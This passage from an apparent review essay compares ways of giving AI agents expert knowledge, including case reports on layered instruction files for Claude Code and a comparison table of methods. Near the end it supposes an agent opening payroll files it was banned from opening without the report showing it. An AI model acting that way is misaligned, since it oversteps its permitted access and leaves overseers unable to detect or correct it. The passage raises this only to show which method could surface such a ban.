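Four agents then built a website for school research projects. The later faults were in the display and in how data passed between parts, and none required changing the basic design. Zigler attributes this to the preparation but acknowledges that his background in teaching and software may have contributed. He classified seven of the twelve teams as having planned before they coded, so planning alone didn't set this project apart.

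*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) covers 283 sessions over 70 days in which Vasilopoulos, a chemist by training, used Claude Code to build a multiplayer simulation with 108,000 lines of code. The instructions began as a single file of about 100 lines and grew to roughly 26,000 lines in three layers. Every agent reads a general file of 660 lines. Another 19 files contain briefings for agents doing particular kinds of work, and 34 more, which agents look up when needed, describe individual parts of the program. Agents therefore don't receive all the instructions at once, which is sensible given that the longest skill files in *SkillsBench* hardly helped.

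Vasilopoulos's working rule was to write down anything he had explained twice. For example, the simulation's shop kept losing messages between players' computers, and he had to correct the agent several times. He then had the lessons recorded in a 126-line guide, and the next feature with the same difficulty worked on the first attempt. Another time, a search for documents about one part of the program found nothing. Vasilopoulos realised that nobody had described that part, and had an agent do so before changing the code.

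Keeping the guides up to date took one to two hours a week. At least twice, an agent followed an outdated guide and wrote code that looked correct but failed in testing. An accountant's standing instructions would carry the same risk. If the firm changes its budget in March and the instructions still refer to the September revision, the agent will have no reason to ask which budget to use.

### Which method reaches which knowledge

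None of these studies compared the methods on the same task, so the table lists what each method requires and the evidence for it without ranking them.

| Method | Expert's time | Knowledge it can reach | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview led by a model | About half an hour, including reading and a questionnaire (Korn and colleagues) | What the expert can say when asked | Students playing clients, and simulated clients |
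| Rules from past work | None, if records already exist | Habits that show in the work, even if the expert can't explain them | A preregistered experiment with novices, scored by a model |
| Corrections to drafts | Up to about an hour (Wolter and colleagues) | Faults the expert recognises on sight | Five experts and no control group |
| Help during the work | 79 seconds per hard task (Wang and colleagues) | Advice on a failure the agent has noticed | Ten players of a video game |
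| Standing documents | Two hours at the start (Zigler) or one to two hours a week (Vasilopoulos) | Anything the expert has already had to explain | Two case reports |

The accountant's two hardest omissions need different methods. Hidden refunds leave traces in old reports and corrections, so a model could learn the rule from them even if the accountant never states it. But a report looks the same whether or not the agent opened the payroll files it was banned from opening, so the accountant would have nothing to correct. Nor would the agent fail and ask for help. An interview could bring up the ban if its checklist included confidential files, and the ban could then go in a standing document for every later agent.
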